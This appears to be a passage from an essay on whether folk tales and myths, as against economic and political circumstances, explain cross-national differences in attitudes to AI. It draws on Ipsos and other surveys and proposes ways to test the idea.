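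Japan had a story of artificial things rising against their owners long before *R.U.R.* Unlike in the European tales, the owners' fault is ingratitude, so an off switch or a clearer order would not have helped them. As a guide to AI, the story has the same weakness as the one about the angry jinni, because a discarded model doesn't resent being discarded. But someone who took it seriously might worry more about how people treat machines than about how to restrain them.

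Japanese funerals for robot dogs fit that reading. From 2015, priests at a temple in Chiba, east of Tokyo, held services for Aibo dogs, which Sony no longer repaired, before engineers took them apart for spare parts. The head priest, Bungen Oi, said that all things have a bit of soul. The owners were thanking their dogs and saying goodbye, which has little to do with whether anyone could control a powerful AI.

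Scholars have warned against relying too heavily on such scenes. Selma Šabanović argued in 2014 that engineers and officials had partly invented Japan's "robotics culture" by combining traditions that suited the technology. In 2007 Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published a survey of attitudes to robots among 467 people in seven countries. The Japanese participants were less positive than the stereotype implies, and the Americans were the most positive. About half the participants came from online groups for Aibo enthusiasts, so they don't represent their countries, but the result still counts against the view that the difference is obvious.

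Western stories have also spread, and few people with an internet connection know only their own culture's tales. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal's collection *Imagining AI* (2023) describes how people in many parts of the world have imagined intelligent machines. Their ideas vary with religion, literature and film, but Hollywood's version dominates well beyond the English-speaking countries. In June 2026, Telangana Today ran an Indian news agency's article on the dangers of AI under the headline *From ‘terminator’ to reality?*, a reference to an American film.

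### Thirty-two countries

Opinion of AI does differ greatly between countries. The polling company Ipsos questioned 23,532 adults in 32 countries between 20 March and 3 April 2026, and Malay Mail (2026) published these figures:

| Where | AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | AI products make me excited |
|---|---|---|
| China | 85% | 83% |
| Malaysia | 70% | 70% |
| Average of all countries | 55% | 51% |
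| Western Europe | 44% | 38% |
| United States | 38% | 33% |

According to Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), almost as many people worldwide are nervous about AI as are excited about it, and often they are the same people. In the 2025 survey, which Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* summarizes, an average of 52 per cent said they were excited and 53 per cent said they were nervous, so at least 5 per cent must have said both.

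A fifty-point gap between China and the United States is too large to be chance, but some of it may come from who took part. Ipsos surveys people online, and in poorer countries its respondents tend to be richer, better educated and more urban than the general population. The Malaysian sample had 500 people, so its margin of error would be about four points even if Ipsos had drawn them at random.

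The regional pattern only partly fits the Western-myth thesis. Ipsos found that people in Latin America, like those in Asia, were more excited about AI than people in Europe and North America. Yet most Latin Americans grow up with stories of Eden, Babel and the devil, as Europeans do, and their languages have the same idiom about Pandora's box. Malaysia and Indonesia, two of the most enthusiastic countries in the 2025 survey, have Muslim majorities, and the Quran tells of Adam's expulsion from the garden and of the jinn who laboured for Solomon.

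An earlier poll, the World Risk Poll of 2019, had different results. About 150,000 people in 142 countries were asked whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next twenty years. About half of Latin Americans expected harm, slightly more than in North America, compared with roughly one in nine people in East Asia. These regional differences would fit the thesis, but it doesn't explain why Latin America was among the more hopeful regions in 2026, since the region's myths had not changed in seven years. The polls' different questions and samples may account for the shift, or opinion may have changed.

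Japan doesn't fit neatly on either side. In Ipsos's 2023 survey, about a quarter of Japanese respondents said AI products made them nervous, the lowest share of any country surveyed. But around the same time, Japan's communications ministry found that only 9 per cent of Japanese people had used generative AI, compared with 46 per cent of Americans and 56 per cent of Chinese. Japanese respondents may have been less nervous just because they had not yet encountered AI much.

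None of these polls covered losing control of AI. Someone can be excited about AI products and still want strict limits on them, as Singh seems to. Xiao Ge and colleagues addressed control more directly in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024), for which they asked people to describe their ideal AI. Chinese participants considered it less important to control AI than white Americans did, and more important to feel connected to it. Black Americans' answers had something in common with both. The researchers relate the difference to whether people see themselves as separate from their surroundings or as part of them. The study is the best evidence here that culture affects the wish for control, but the researchers call it preliminary, and it has no data on which tales participants had heard.

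### What else differs between countries

Differences between countries other than their stories, such as expected prosperity, could also explain their attitudes to AI. Ipsos found in 2025 that the countries most excited about AI, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, tended to be those where most people thought it would help the economy. People whose incomes have risen along with new technology have some reason to expect that to continue. But a person who likes AI will probably say yes to both questions, which weakens the evidence that expecting prosperity makes people excited about AI.

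Trust in government could also affect attitudes to AI, since people who expect the state to step in have less reason to fear a new technology. On average, 54 per cent of people in the 2025 survey trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. But where a government promotes AI and punishes critics, some people may give pollsters the approved answer to any question about AI.

Age probably explains little of the gap between China and the United States, the two countries furthest apart in the table, because their median ages are about 40 and 39. It may explain more of the gap with Europe for Malaysians and Indonesians, who are on average much younger than Europeans.

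Fear of losing work may also explain why attitudes to AI differ between countries, but surveys need to distinguish expecting a job to change from expecting to lose it. Malay Mail reported that 84 per cent of Malaysians expected AI to change how they do their jobs within five years, against an average of 62 per cent, yet they were more excited than most. An office worker in Ohio with a mortgage and employer-provided health insurance may see the same forecast as a threat.

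These explanations are hard to separate by comparing countries, because rich countries also tend to be older, slower-growing and Western. Thirty-two countries are too few to separate so many overlapping differences, and they aren't independent cases, since neighbours copy one another's laws, films, opinions and folktales.

Changes over time are more informative. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that in many of the 30 countries Ipsos surveyed, the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI rose between 2022 and 2025. Old tales can't explain such a quick change, or why the American parties changed places. They might account for part of the lasting gap between countries.

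The thesis has better versions than the one about punished makers. In *Myth, Angst, and AI*, Coeckelbergh argues that myths are an important way cultures make sense of technology. That seems right about Singh, who used a tale his audience knew to explain a worry about hacking that officials in many countries share. Coeckelbergh's claim can hold even if the tale didn't cause the worry. The philosopher Yuk Hui makes a more fundamental claim than one about individual tales. Schneider and Yu (2025) explain his view that there is "no one single technology", because each culture develops technology within its own understanding of the cosmos. Hui may well be right, but a survey about AI products would be a poor way to find out, particularly when people in Shanghai and Chicago use rather similar chatbots.

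### Separating stories from circumstances

Researchers could learn more by comparing people within one country. Children of Chinese and Indian immigrants in the United States live under the same economy and government as their neighbours, but only some of them heard about the Monkey King or Bhasmasura at home. Researchers could survey them on which tales they know and how they would control AI. If those who know a tale well favour its remedy, and others from similar families don't, the tale is a plausible cause of the preference. This would not be proof, because parents who tell old stories may differ from other parents in other ways.

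Television offers a stronger test, because reception often depends on chance features of geography. Resuf Ahmed, Dean Yang and colleagues studied the serial of the *Ramayana* that Indian state television began broadcasting in 1987. They compared places with stronger and weaker signals and found that the Hindu nationalist party later did better where more people could watch. This is evidence that an old story, retold to a mass audience, can affect public life for years. The same approach might work for a series about the Monkey King, if anyone has records of who could receive it and later asked those people about AI.

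Researchers could give people in India, China and the United States different tales, including those of Bhasmasura, Sun Wukong's headband and the fisherman's jinni, and ask which remedy they prefer. If readers of the same tale chose the same remedy in all three countries, the tale's content would matter more than its origin. If national differences stayed the same whichever tale people read, and shrank among those with similar job prospects and trust in government, circumstances would better explain the differences.
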